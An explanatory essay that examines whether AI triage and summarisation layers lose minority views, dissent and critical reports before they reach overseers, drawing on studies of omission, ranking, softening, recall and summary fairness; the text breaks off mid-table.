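# Do AI triage layers silently drop the dissent that overseers most need to see?

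## What does it mean for an AI triage layer to drop dissent?

An AI triage layer is a model that filters, groups, ranks or summarises incoming material before a person with authority sees it. Hospitals use such models to process staff accident reports for the managers responsible for preventing further accidents. Governments use them on the letters and survey answers they receive when ministers consult the public about a planned law, and AI developers use them on logs and test results too long for anyone to read. A raw signal is an item as it arrived, such as an incident report, a complaint, a consultation response, or a red-team finding (a weakness that testers found by deliberately attacking a system). The overseer is the person or body that must decide or act based on what the layer passes on. Overseers need to see rare but important objections, and it is not obvious that the layer passes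 them on.

### From raw signal to overseer

All four operations have everyday examples. An email program filters when it moves a message to the spam folder. A landlord's office groups when it puts forty letters about damp under one heading. An emergency nurse ranks when sending a patient with chest pain in ahead of one with a sprained ankle. A colleague summarises when turning an hour's meeting into half a page of minutes.

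Working systems tend to chain these operations. One example is Consult, a tool that the UK government built for public consultations. According to DSIT's *Consult*, a transparency record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a language model first labels each free-text response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal. It then draws topics from batches of responses, merges similar topics and rewrites them in neutral wording, so that a topic no longer carries a stance. Finally, it assigns each response to the topics it fits. Officials get charts and a list of themes such as "descriptive food labelling". The department describes this as a first stage, followed by deeper analysis by human analysts, but the analysts start from those themes.

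Overseers can use a summary and still see the raw signals. OECD's *AI Consultation Summary* (2026) describes a government project in which AI tools helped staff summarise responses while people still read and checked every one. Staff there can notice what the model left out. Omissions become a problem when nobody reads the original responses.

### Minority views, dissent and critical items

People who worry about lost dissent often mean one of three things. A minority view is one held by few of the people who wrote in, whether or not it is correct or important. Dissent is an item that contradicts the prevailing view or the course the overseer has chosen. A critical item is one that would change the overseer's decision if the overseer saw it.

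Dissent can come from a large majority. In 2024 the UK government consulted on its preferred option, which was to let AI developers train models on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a progress statement from the technology and culture departments (DSIT and DCMS), reports that 88% of the 10,112 people who answered online wanted licences to be required in all cases, while only 3% backed the government's option. Hardly any of those 8,900 or so objections was critical on its own, though together they were hard to miss. If a model had dropped a hundred of them, ministers would still have read "88%". Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* reported that by 18 March 2026 the technology secretary was saying the government "no longer has a preferred option". Dissent is also relative, since the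 3% disagreed with most other respondents but agreed with the ministers.

A minority view can be neither dissent nor critical. Suppose three of the two thousand people responding to a consultation on new bus routes ask for larger print on the timetables. Nobody opposes the request, and the choice of routes does not depend on it.

A critical item can be a factual finding rather than an opinion. NHS England runs England's public health service. Its *Ensuring timely updates to clinical risk assessment and management triage tools* describes how a team reviewing incident records learned that some emergency departments might be using outdated versions of a tool for deciding which patients to treat first. The old versions gave different priorities for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The finding involved no disagreement, but it still led regional teams to have the hospitals check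 their systems.

Critical items also tend to come in very small numbers. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Guidance for Industry* on drug safety says that even one well-documented case report can count as a signal, particularly if the event is extremely rare in people who do not take the drug. NHS England's *Reviewing patient safety events and developing advice and guidance* says that a single incident can often lead to a focused review, in which clinicians search older records for the same pattern.

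This is why a layer can be fair to minorities and still drop the one report that mattered. Suppose a hospital's night staff write 100 of its 1,000 reports. Ninety-nine concern understaffing, and one describes an infusion pump that delivered ten times the set dose. A summary that gives a tenth of its length to the night staff, all of it about understaffing, represents them in exact proportion. It would pass any test that compares night staff with day staff, even though it omits the pump report, because such a test measures how groups are treated rather than whether a particular report gets through. A layer can also fail the other way, by including the pump report and ignoring everything else the night staff wrote.

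The hardest case is when all three coincide, such as when a lone tester reports that a product everyone else wants to launch is unsafe.

### Left out, ranked too low, or softened

The simplest way for a triage layer to drop dissent is to leave it out. In ETHOS's *LLMs In The Public Sector* (2025), Harvard computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Elena Glassman give the example of meeting minutes. A summary built around the final consensus and action items may omit the concerns people raised along the way, so anyone who reads only the summary won't see them.

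Ranking can lose a report while keeping it in the queue, by placing it below the cutoff, the rank or score below which nobody reads. *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs* (2026) tested models that assign severity levels to software bug reports. One of them, a version of Meta's Llama 3 trained for the task, missed 64% of the reports that belonged in the "Critical" class. Most of the misses across the models landed just one level down, but a team that opens only the top level will still never see those reports.

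Softening keeps an item's topic but weakens its claim, urgency or opposition. For example, "Do not launch until someone replaces the valve" becomes "some respondents raised questions about the valve". *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) lists ten types of error in AI summaries of financial texts, including a related one, the dropped negation, which can turn an objection into support. Another error on the list has the opposite effect to softening, because the summary drops the hedging and makes a tentative claim sound definite. Consult's neutral topics soften responses mildly by design. A shopkeeper who fears that a ban will ruin her and a rival who welcomes it could both end up under a heading like "effects on small shops". The tool records agreement and disagreement separately, but an official who skims only the list of topics will not see the opposition.

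Any of these losses is silent if nothing in the output shows that the item existed. If a ranked list ends with "980 reports not shown", the overseer can at least see that reports were left out. A spam folder keeps the message where its owner can look for it, and a "possible spam" tag, which the ETHOS article offers as a better model, leaves it in plain view. Softening can be harder to notice than omission, because the topic is present and the overseer has little reason to look further.

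Silent losses are hard to catch because, unlike false statements, they leave no sentence in the summary for a checker to compare with the source. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) points out that a summary can lack a decision, a condition or a qualification on which the meaning depends, even when the source supports every word.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how well AI checkers detect omissions compared with other errors. The researchers took notes of medical consultations and made a damaged copy of each, with one fact removed, added or altered. AI checkers then scored both versions against the transcript. Across eight checker designs, the rate at which the damaged version got the lower score was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for removed facts, where 0.5 is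 chance. The weakness may be specific to machines, since Fox and colleagues cite a separate study in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as other errors.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found the same gap outside medicine, when older open models reviewed lists of acceptable answers. The two smaller models caught 71% and 86% of the wrong entries the experimenters had planted, but noticed only 10% and 15% of the missing ones. A much larger model recovered 37.5% of the missing entries, but also proposed more than five unwarranted additions for every list that had nothing wrong with it.

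All these checkers could see the source or the task itself, while an overseer with only the summary has less information. Omissions are also common, at least in medicine. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) report in *OmitEHR* that evaluations now find them to be the most frequent failure in AI summaries of patient records.

### Counting what gets through

Suppose 1,000 reports reach a safety office in a week. Ten of them are critical, and the staff have time to read 20.

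Prevalence is the share of critical items among all incoming items, here 1%. That figure is realistic, since in NHS England's *Quarter 4 2025/26 (January, February, March 2026)*, about 1% of incidents graded for physical harm (7,737 of 739,846) were severe or fatal. Severity is only a stand-in for how critical an item is, because a death whose cause everyone already understands may change no decision, while a near miss with a new device may change several.

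Suppose a model now chooses the 20 reports, and six of them are critical. Recall is the share of all critical reports that the layer passes on, here six out of ten, or 60%. Precision is the share of passed reports that are critical, here six out of 20, or 30%. Because only ten reports are critical and the layer passes on 20, precision cannot exceed 50%, so a modest figure does not by itself mean the model chose badly.

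Accuracy is the share of all 1,000 reports that the layer classified correctly, and it is a misleading measure here.

| What the layer passes on | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing at all | 0% | undefined | 99.0% |
| 20 reports, none critical | 0% | 0% | 97.0% |
| 20 reports, 6 critical | 60% | 30% | 98.2% |
| 20 reports, all 10 critical ones among them | 100% | 50% | 99.0% |

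A layer that discards every report is right about the 990 ordinary ones and wrong about the other ten, so it has 99% accuracy but zero recall. The best possible layer, if it fills all 20 places, also has 99% accuracy. The useful layer in the third row has lower accuracy than the useless one in the first. The textbook chapter *Evaluation in information retrieval* (2009) rejects accuracy as a measure for search engines on the same grounds, because normally more than 99.9% of documents are irrelevant to a query.

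In *LLM4SCREENLIT*, Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025) re-examined a benchmark in which language models screened research papers for medical reviews. One small model, Gemma 7B, rejected all 4,496 papers it classified, including the 172 relevant ones, yet its accuracy was 96.17%. Llama 3.1 8B found 82 of the relevant papers, but its accuracy was only 91.80%. Anyone choosing between the two by accuracy would have picked Gemma, even though it found no relevant papers. Madeyski and colleagues prefer to report "lost evidence", the share of relevant papers a model misses (one minus recall).

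A layer can reach 100% recall by passing everything, but that leaves more for people to read. In *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026), models sorting articles about cyberattacks often had recall above 0.90 but precision typically below 0.40, so well over half of what they accepted was irrelevant. For the bug reports, reading everything that the tuned Llama 3 rated "Major" or higher would catch 95% of the critical ones. But that would be 57% of the reports in the test set, or about 74% if severities were mixed as in the full pool, far more than an office with time for 20 in 1,000 could read.

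Summaries need another measure because they do not simply pass or withhold items. Coverage is how well a summary reflects one person's submission, by a stated measure. If the measure counts points, and three of the four points in a letter appear in the summary, coverage of that letter is 75%. Whether that is good enough depends on whether the missing point was the one about the pump. Average coverage can mislead in the same way as accuracy. A summary that fully reflects 990 submissions and contains nothing from the ten critical ones has an average coverage of 99%.

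### Why have a layer at all?

The best argument for a triage layer is that nobody can read everything, and in many places nobody did before AI models arrived. NHS England's *Overview of patient safety event recording systems* reports an intake of roughly 3 million records a year. The national team reviews around 32,000 of them, about 1%, chosen largely by how much harm the patient suffered. The two figures may come from different years, and hospitals also look at their own incidents. Still, a set of rules about severity keeps most of what staff write down from ever reaching a national reviewer. In Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem*, Beth Simone Noveck writes that agencies across government also collect input they cannot process, and that residents' ideas get lost in the bureaucracy.

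People can read every response to a consultation if someone pays for it. After the copyright consultation, the UK government promised that a human would read every response without AI, and about 80 officials worked through some 11,500 responses. A review of the water industry drew more than 50,000 responses. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that the AI tool Consult sorted those into themes in about two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results.

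The quality of the sorting was also respectable. In the government's headline comparison, the tool agreed with at least one of two expert groups 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. This overstates the tool's advantage, because matching either of two groups is easier than matching one. The gap is narrower on the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The tool scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, which scored 0.74 against each other. These scores measure how well the tool assigns common themes, so they are weak evidence of how it handles a lone objection that fits none of them.

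Staff who pick 20 of the 1,000 reports at random each week will find an average of 0.2 critical reports, and none in about 82 weeks out of 100. A triage layer with a recall of only 30% would find three every week. Few offices choose at random, so the fair comparison is with whatever they did before, whether that was a severity rule, a junior colleague or reading until the end of the day. But a fluent summary of all 1,000 reports can leave staff believing that they have heard from everyone, whereas staff who read only 20 know that they haven't read the other 980.

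## How does an objection get lost on the way up?

A triage layer can lose an objection without any bias against it. In many layers, one model condenses each report, another condenses a department's reports into a page, and a third turns the pages into a briefing. If each stage keeps any given item with probability 0.8, whatever the item is about, an objection has about a 51% chance of reaching the briefing.

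### Repetition

An objection that one person raises has to get through all three stages, so it reaches the overseer with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.51. If ten people raise the same objection separately, the probability that all ten copies are lost is 0.49 to the tenth power, which is less than 0.001. At least one copy therefore arrives with probability above 0.999. Even though the layer treats every copy alike, a common objection is almost certain to reach the overseer, while a lone one is lost about half the time.

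This calculation assumes that each stage decides on each copy independently of what happened to the other copies and of what earlier stages decided. The results change a good deal without that assumption.

| How the losses happen | A point made once | A point made by ten people |
|---|---|---|
| Every stage decides on every copy independently | 0.51 | above 0.999 |
| The first stage merges surviving copies into one theme | 0.51 | 0.64 |
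| Each stage keeps or drops all the copies together | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| The layer always keeps 80% of kinds of point and never keeps the rest | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Merging matters because the last two stages then treat the ten copies as a single item. In the bottom row, the layer always keeps or drops the same kinds of objection, so adding stages or copies makes no difference. If the layer always drops a certain kind of objection, the overseer won't see it even if a thousand people make it.

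Real models seem to choose what to include more by fixed preference than by chance. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models, most of them now old, by having each summarise the same documents five times. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, a model's five runs agreed at about 0.75 to 0.80 on which claims to include. A second pass by the same model would therefore mostly have dropped the same claims, although the settings allowed only modest randomness, and summarising one document repeatedly is not quite the same as reading ten people's letters.

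An experiment modelled on the telephone game supports the same conclusion. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed a 195-word news article through 100 successive calls to Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, telling it each time to share the important parts with the next AI agent. About two-thirds of the 26 details they tracked vanished within 20 steps, but a third lasted all 100. If the loss had continued at a constant rate, fewer than one in 200 would have lasted that long. The model may have tended to keep those particular details, or it may have stopped cutting once the text was down to about 50 words.

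The arithmetic holds under its assumptions, but it is only plausible that rarity alone causes working systems to drop objections. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that summaries reflected minority opinions less well, and attributed the gap on one question, about tariffs, to the scarcity of such responses. But minority opinions may also differ in length, wording or strength. To isolate the effect of rarity, a test could add the same objection to the same set of responses once, then ten times, and compare how often it appears in the summaries.

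### Grouping

A grouping layer converts each message into a list of numbers, so that messages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then groups messages with similar numbers into clusters, and a model writes a label for each cluster for the overseer to read.

Diaz-Rodriguez (2025) built a system of this kind and published examples of its failures in *Summaries as Centroids for Interpretable and Scalable Text Clustering*. One cluster held questions about booking train tickets along with the message "I need to cancel my ticket and get a refund." The model labelled the cluster "Questions about booking train tickets", which left out the cancellation and the refund. Diaz-Rodriguez calls this minority-topic overshadowing, where the most common subject in a cluster supplies the label for everything in it. In another example, customers wanted the bank to block their lost or stolen cards,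 and the model labelled the cluster "Questions about using the banking service."

Labels become riskier when the model reads only part of the cluster. To save money, one version of the system writes each label from ten messages. A random sample of ten from a cluster of 200 will include a lone cancellation 5% of the time. Even if ten of the 200 messages are cancellations, the sample will miss all of them 59% of the time. The system can also choose messages that differ from one another, which should improve those odds.

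The usual tests would not reveal the problem. On all five of Diaz-Rodriguez's benchmarks, the ten-message version sorted messages into the right groups slightly more often than the equivalent version that read whole clusters. Those benchmarks measure only the grouping, and a cancellation can be placed in a reasonable group whose label hides it.

The train example shows that grouping can hide a request, but Diaz-Rodriguez paraphrased the cases and did not report how often they occur. More specific labels may be part of the remedy. *RAILS* (2026), which describes another clustering system, includes a prompt for support tickets that gives "Flight Cancellation Refund" as an example of a good label and "Booking Issue" as one to avoid. But the same prompt requires exactly one category per ticket, so if a customer wants a refund and also mentions a smell of burning, the ticket will probably end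 up under refunds.

Layers can also merge opinions that conflict. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of using an AI model to summarise film reviews. In one, the model reconciled the critics' views while writing. In the other, a separate procedure first worked out the balance of opinion on aspects such as plot and pacing, and the model only put the result into words. An AI judge then scored out of ten how clearly each summary showed the critics' disagreements.

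When the separate procedure did the reconciling, the score rose from 1.2 to 6.4 with a small Llama model but fell from 6.7 to 5.1 with GPT-5. The small model's summaries were poor in other ways too, so they lost more than disagreement. Still, the comparison comes close to isolating the merging step, and it suggests that stronger models handle that step much better on their own.

### The length limit

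A length limit forces the model to leave out what it ranks as least important. Trienes and colleagues isolated this cause by asking for summaries of the same documents in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. Even the 10-word summaries of clinical trials included the condition under treatment, but summaries shorter than 100 words mostly left out the study design and the statistical significance of the results.

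The models often cut material that experts would have kept. Physicians rated the importance of statistical results five out of five, while the models' behaviour implied a rating of 2.5. Across medicine, astrophysics, computational linguistics and meetings, the correlation between the models' implied ratings and the experts' ratings averaged 0.24. The experts did not agree closely with one another either, so there is no single correct ranking, but an overseer cannot assume that a model will keep what the overseer considers important.

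Newer models also drop arguments when space is short. In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026) put 28 contested questions to eight models, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, and compared the answers with a list of standard arguments. Every model covered fewer of these arguments as the word limit tightened. Depending on the model, only 13% to 22% of the arguments appeared reliably at every limit from 50 to 200 words. The models answered from their own knowledge, so this is weaker evidence about what happens to a letter someone has sent in.

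There is therefore good evidence that length limits cause losses. It is less clear whether unusual content is lost first, although *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) asserts that exceptions and edge cases are. In the clinical trials that Trienes and colleagues used, adverse effects appeared in only 26% of the documents but were consistently represented in the summaries. However, each document was summarized separately, so a rare side effect in one trial did not compete for space with the findings of 199 others.

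Objections may get lost because they compete with other arguments for space. Ghafouri and Ferrara took eight arguments, four about allowing apartment buildings in areas of single-family homes and four about a controversial speaker on campus. They sent each argument through 100 steps alone, and then together with the other three on its topic. Arguments classed as weak, meaning less likely to come to mind or persuade, lost 15 percentage points more of their content when grouped than when alone, compared with 3 points more for strong arguments.

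With only eight arguments, that difference could be chance (p = 0.13), although some individual drops were large. The argument that denser housing reduces emissions kept 34% of its content when it appeared alone and 14% when it appeared with other arguments. Which side an argument was on made no difference overall. The weak arguments were not necessarily wrong; one was that residents should have a say in zoning decisions.

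A layer may have a length limit even if nobody sets one. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) found that models tend to write summaries of about 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), almost regardless of input length. That is about half of one percent of a 96,000-token input. Asking for more detail on a shorter text only lengthened the summary from roughly 400 tokens to 600.

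*Gavel* (2026) found that models wrote much shorter summaries of the longest legal cases than humans did. As cases got longer, the models' recall of key information fell, while precision often held steady or rose. But within a model family, summary length explained little of the difference in quality, so allowing longer summaries may not restore what models leave out when the input is long.

Compression becomes severe when summaries are summarised again. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a pipeline for finding patterns in the logs of AI agents under training. One model condensed each log from about 50,000 tokens to 10,000. The next stage condensed 36 of those summaries into another 10,000 tokens, which left an average of about 280 tokens, or one long paragraph, for each log. An oddity in a single log had to share that space with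 everything else kept from the log, though the first model was asked to note anomalous behaviour.

Extra stages can also reduce omissions. *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025) tested a seven-step system for summarising meetings, with separate steps for extracting facts, judging their relevance and planning an outline. Three versions that merged some of the steps all omitted more. The three-stage arithmetic fits a chain in which every stage shortens the previous stage's output, but it fits less well when an early stage only makes a careful list.

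### The instruction

A good summary covers what is typical of the material. If 1,000 hospital reports are mostly about falls and late medication, the summary will be too. A single report of a faulty pump is a much better response to a request to flag anything that needs attention, because that request is for exceptions. An instruction to summarise is therefore a plausible cause of lost objections, but a pilot that compared the two requests on six reports is too small to show how large the effect is.

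There is firmer evidence that wording changes tone. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiment, 96% of the anxious messages still read as anxious after 100 steps between AI agents. The researchers then told the model to share the text with a human reader, and after that single step only 27% read as anxious and 55% read as hopeful. The share of angry messages that still read as angry fell from 94% to 59%. A worried nurse's report could change in the same way just before it reached the manager.

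The same switch of instruction left the number of surviving facts in the news article almost unchanged, from 8.7 to 8.8. The switch also changed more than the audience, because the new instruction no longer asked for "the important parts". Relay experiments are sensitive to such wording. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) warns that telling agents to pass a message on "as accurately as possible" may help it survive.

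Saying what a summary is for does not guarantee a better summary. *Preserving What Matters* (2026) replaced a request for fewer than 100 words with a request for whatever a service agent would find most useful, with no word limit. The best score fell on all four sets of documents. Because the length limit and the stated purpose changed together, the comparison can't separate their effects.

Another approach is to make the model count opinions before it writes. In *REFER* (Huang, Fayek and Zhang, 2025), one AI agent tallies how common each opinion is, and others write the summary, check it against the tally and correct it. Aghaebe and colleagues describe this approach as more reliable with large models than with small ones. It can correct a summary that overrepresents the majority, but a proportional summary would still give only a thousandth of its space to an objection raised by one person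 in a thousand.

### Tentative phrasing

People who report a problem are often unsure of it and say something like "I may be wrong, but the new pump seems to stick." A model can remove the doubt and pass on the claim, or drop the whole remark.

The news article in Ghafouri and Ferrara's first experiment was about a city's plan to renovate its libraries, and it quoted a councilman who thought the timeline was unrealistic and the budget likely to grow. Of the details that the researchers tracked, seven were claims, hedges or quotations, and five of those seven expressed doubts about the plan. These categories were among the fastest to disappear, and claims and hedges had a half-life of one step. The name of the city survived in every run, and the $4.7 million budget usually did. A reader of the final version would probably have known which city was spending the money and how much, but not that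 anyone had doubts about the plan.

One article cannot show whether the model dropped the doubts because they were doubts or because of the form they took. Another of their experiments isolated the phrasing by using ten short texts that gave the same facts about artificial sweeteners with different degrees of certainty. After 100 steps, all ten had moved to a similar, moderate tone. On a ten-point scale of assertiveness, the two most tentative texts gained an average of 1.7 points and the three most emphatic lost 2.3. The model weakened strong language at least as much as it strengthened weak language, so a firm "do not launch" could be softened too.

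Summaries may be especially likely to drop informal doubt. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that when models compressed transcripts of Japanese medical videos, they removed conversational hedges, while formal expressions of uncertainty became relatively more prominent. This suggests that "it sort of sticks sometimes" is more likely to be dropped than "intermittent failure cannot be excluded". *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) reports a related and persistent tendency in many models to exaggerate the scope of scientific findings.

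These experiments show that models alter expressions of doubt. It is plausible, but not shown, that models also drop an objection because its author sounded unsure. The sweetener experiment scored tone and did not count how many claims survived. A test would need to place a firm and a tentative version of the same objection in otherwise identical piles.

### Training

Developers commonly train models by having a person or another model pick the better of two answers, then making answers like the winner more likely. A judge who has not read the source carefully can pick the smoother of two summaries without noticing that it leaves out an objection.

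Readers do seem susceptible to that mistake. Ghafouri and Ferrara recruited about 200 people for each of five kinds of text and showed them either the original or the version relayed through the chain. People found the relayed versions more credible and more polished, but remembered fewer facts from them and rated them less balanced. Training guided by ratings like these would reward some of the losses.

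Where judges favour longer summaries, training would instead encourage models to leave more in. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) cites earlier findings that length alone can strongly affect which answer people or models prefer.

On agreeableness, *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites work by Ulmer and colleagues in which models prioritized helpfulness and decisiveness over expressing uncertainty. Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that training for helpfulness explains why anxious messages turned hopeful when a human was about to read them. But they used one finished model and did not vary its training, so the link between training rewards and lost objections remains untested. Testing it would require training copies of the same model with different rewards. Training can also pass on mistakes more directly, when a model learns from labels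 that past triage staff assigned.

### Why softening passes a check for topics

A summary that softens an objection, unlike one that omits it, still mentions its subject, so a check for the subject won't reveal the change. Someone who checks only that the summary mentions a faulty valve will find it and move on, even if the summary leaves out the demand to stop the launch.

Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan used a scoring system that catches one way an objection can get lost. It records whether an answer asserts each argument, raises it only to dismiss it, or leaves it out. One answer from Grok 4 on capital punishment raised arguments for abolition but rejected them. A simple check for topics would have counted both sides as present.

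Automatic measures of similarity can miss softening too. In the library article, the final text still scored about 0.78 for similarity of meaning to the original, although two-thirds of the details were gone. Ghafouri and Ferrara saw a subtler change in a balanced text about data privacy. The original presented views as ones people held, using phrases such as "one perspective emphasizes", but the final versions tended to present a tidy framework of principles. The share of versions that mentioned any trade-off fell from 100% to 59%. Much of the disagreement had turned into a list of considerations, but the text hardly became more partisan, so a check for political slant would have found little wrong.

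A better check compares how strongly the source and the summary state the claim. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes six questions about this kind of certainty, such as whether the summary leaves out words like "may" and "suggests". Four of the six test for overstatement. An overseer worried about dissent also needs to check for understatement, where the summary makes the writer sound less certain or less urgent than they were.

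Models do not always soften a text, so shifts in both directions matter. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that most of the older models it tested changed the framing of about 15% of texts. In news interviews, shifts from negative to neutral were about as common as shifts from neutral to negative. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers* (2026) found that AI summaries reduced negative emotion overall, but it also examined 70 articles that expressed no fear and whose three summaries all sounded more fearful. Most often, these summaries had condensed a criticism or threat and weakened the hedging around it.

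## Do AI summaries of public opinion leave out minority views?

On average, AI summaries reflect unusual opinions somewhat less well than common ones. The main evidence comes from DeliberationBank, the collection of opinions and ratings behind *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* Every model in that study showed this gap, but the averages don't measure how often a summary leaves out someone's opinion entirely.

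### How people and a trained judge scored the summaries

The researchers collected 3,000 opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions. Five questions had two sides, such as whether the government should accept more refugees, and the other five were open, such as how to improve tipping. Five AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, then wrote 750 summaries of batches of these opinions.

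Another 4,500 people judged the summaries, with six people judging each one. They first wrote their own opinion on the question, then rated from 1 to 5 how well the summary reflected it, as a measure of coverage. They also rated how informative and neutral the summary was and whether they would approve of policymakers using it, and compared it with a second summary. Their opinions had not gone into the summaries, so a low coverage rating could mean that nobody in the batch had said anything similar. None of the study's human ratings directly measure how a summary treated the opinions that did go into it.

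The full comparison covered 18 models, too many for people to rate by hand against every opinion, so the researchers trained a small language model as a judge to predict the ratings. The judge takes a question, one person's opinion and a summary, and gives four scores between 0 and 1. The researchers trained it on 3,600 of the 4,500 sets of ratings and tested it on the other 900.

The judge's scores had an average rank correlation of about 0.48 with people's ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The next best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a correlation of about 0.20. The judge's lead was smaller on coverage alone, with 0.47 compared with 0.37 for GPT-5 after it saw five worked examples.

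At that level, the judge accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in people's coverage ratings. Some of the rest is probably noise, because only one person rated each pairing of an opinion with a summary, and nobody knows how closely a second person would have agreed. Averaging over hundreds of opinions removes most of the random error, but not systematic error. The judge might mark down unusual wording even when the summary covers the point, which would exaggerate the gap. It could also give middling scores in unclear cases, which would make a real gap look smaller.

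Two further checks gave weaker results. The judge's ranking of the five summarising models by coverage had a correlation of 0.60 with the human ranking, but with only five models, a random order would do at least as well about 17% of the time. On two new topics, phones in schools and flexible work, the judge's correlation with individual coverage ratings fell from 0.47 to 0.20. The tests on minority views used topics from the judge's training, so this drop matters less for those results than for a government that wants to run the judge on its own consultation.

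### Two definitions of a minority

For those tests, the researchers gathered 1,000 new opinions on whether the Trump administration's tariffs would be good or bad for the US economy and society, and another 1,000 on how AI had changed people's lives.

Participants also said whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most people in the country. Only those who said yes, not those who were unsure, counted as a minority. People can be wrong about this. One self-described minority participant wrote that it was too early to judge the tariffs without more data, which was close to what many others had written.

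The researchers' other definition is based on statistical outliers rather than on what people think of themselves. Software turns each response into 384 numbers that place similar responses close together. A formula called the local outlier factor then divides the average density around a response's 20 nearest neighbours by the density around the response itself. If the neighbours' surroundings are twice as crowded as its own, the factor is 2. Values above 1 suggest that a response is unusual.

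The researchers applied the formula separately to people who were positive, negative and neutral about tariffs, and counted the top 10% of each group as outliers. For AI, they first sorted the responses into eight topics. An outlier therefore need not disagree with the majority. One outlier welcomed tariffs because they restart conversations about race, and another used AI to help ferment kombucha. If just 50 people had opposed the tariffs, only the five with the oddest reasons would have counted as outliers.

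The two definitions pick out almost entirely different people, so feeling unusual seems to have little to do with writing something unusual. Of the people who met at least one definition, 9.0% met both on tariffs and 9.6% did on AI. The reported "intersection rate" for tariffs is 1.8%. If that is a share of all 1,000 responses, 18 people met both definitions, compared with about 12 expected by chance if the two groups were unrelated.

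Neither definition identifies critical items, and the kombucha example is not something a minister needs to know about. The outlier test is closer to the problem of a lone safety objection because it at least covers content that few other people supplied.

### How big is the gap?

Self-described minorities scored lower on coverage than everyone else, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. For outliers, the average gap was 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. The researchers ran the outlier test on all ten questions, with 300 opinions each, and found an average gap of 0.036. The gap ranged only from 0.031 to 0.040 across the 18 models, so switching models would have done little to close it.

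To check whether unequal group sizes had caused the gap, the researchers randomly picked groups of the same sizes. Those groups differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size is very unlikely to explain the gap. The check does not show that rarity caused it, because random groups also lack other traits that could have, such as the less confident tone of many self-described minorities.

A gap of 0.08 is larger than it looks, because people's ratings took up only half of the scale from 0 to 1. To put the ratings and the comparisons between summaries on one scale, the researchers converted a rating of 1 to a score of 0.25 and a rating of 5 to 0.75. A gap of 0.08 is therefore 0.64 of a point on the original five-point scale, which is not trivial. The average gap across the ten questions is 0.29 of a point, and the smallest, on AI, is only 0.16.

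An overseer needs to know how those points are spread. Suppose summaries reflect ordinary opinions at an average of 3.8 out of 5 and outliers at 3.5. Every outlier might have lost 0.3 of a point, in which case a summary would still convey nearly all of them, slightly less well. Or about one outlier in nine might be missing completely, with a rating of 1, while the rest are reflected as well as ordinary opinions. The average is the same in both cases, but a single urgent objection is much more likely to be left out in the second.

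The gap might also differ under other conditions. The researchers asked the models for "an overall summary" without mentioning minority views, whereas the opinion-counting prompts in *REFER* made summaries fairer. The largest batch held 1,000 opinions, but the review of the water industry drew more than 50,000 responses. All 18 models date from 2025 or earlier.

In its fuller analysis, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found that the order of the opinions had no consistent effect on summaries by GPT-5-mini and a mid-sized Qwen model. An earlier abstract of the paper had listed order as a risk.

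### Who disappears from summaries of debates

The order of speeches can greatly affect how a model summarises a debate. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, which contained 1,242 speeches in total.

The method tests whether a reader of the summary could tell what each speaker had said. A separate AI model gets only the summary and a speaker's name, and lists the issues, positions, arguments and proposals that the summary attributes to that person. Software then scores this reconstruction against the original speech, giving zero if the summary leaves the speaker out. Three experts checked 30 reconstructions and judged them accurate 96% of the time.

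Scoring each speaker separately can reveal omissions that are hidden when a whole summary is compared with a whole debate. In the researchers' toy example, John, Paul and Ringo argue about spending money on doughnuts. A common similarity measure fell only from 0.79 to 0.71 when a summary left Ringo out, but fell further, to 0.62, for a legitimate paraphrase. With separate scores for each speaker, leaving out Ringo cut the result from 0.77 to 0.51. But the paraphrase still scored only 0.56, so a low score can also result from paraphrasing.

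Readers can use the researchers' published regression to calculate a speaker's expected score at any point in a debate. In each cell below, the first number is for a model that summarised the whole debate at once, and the second is for a model that worked in stages.

| Model | First speaker | Halfway through | Last speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 → 0.44 | 0.42 → 0.47 | 0.40 → 0.41 |
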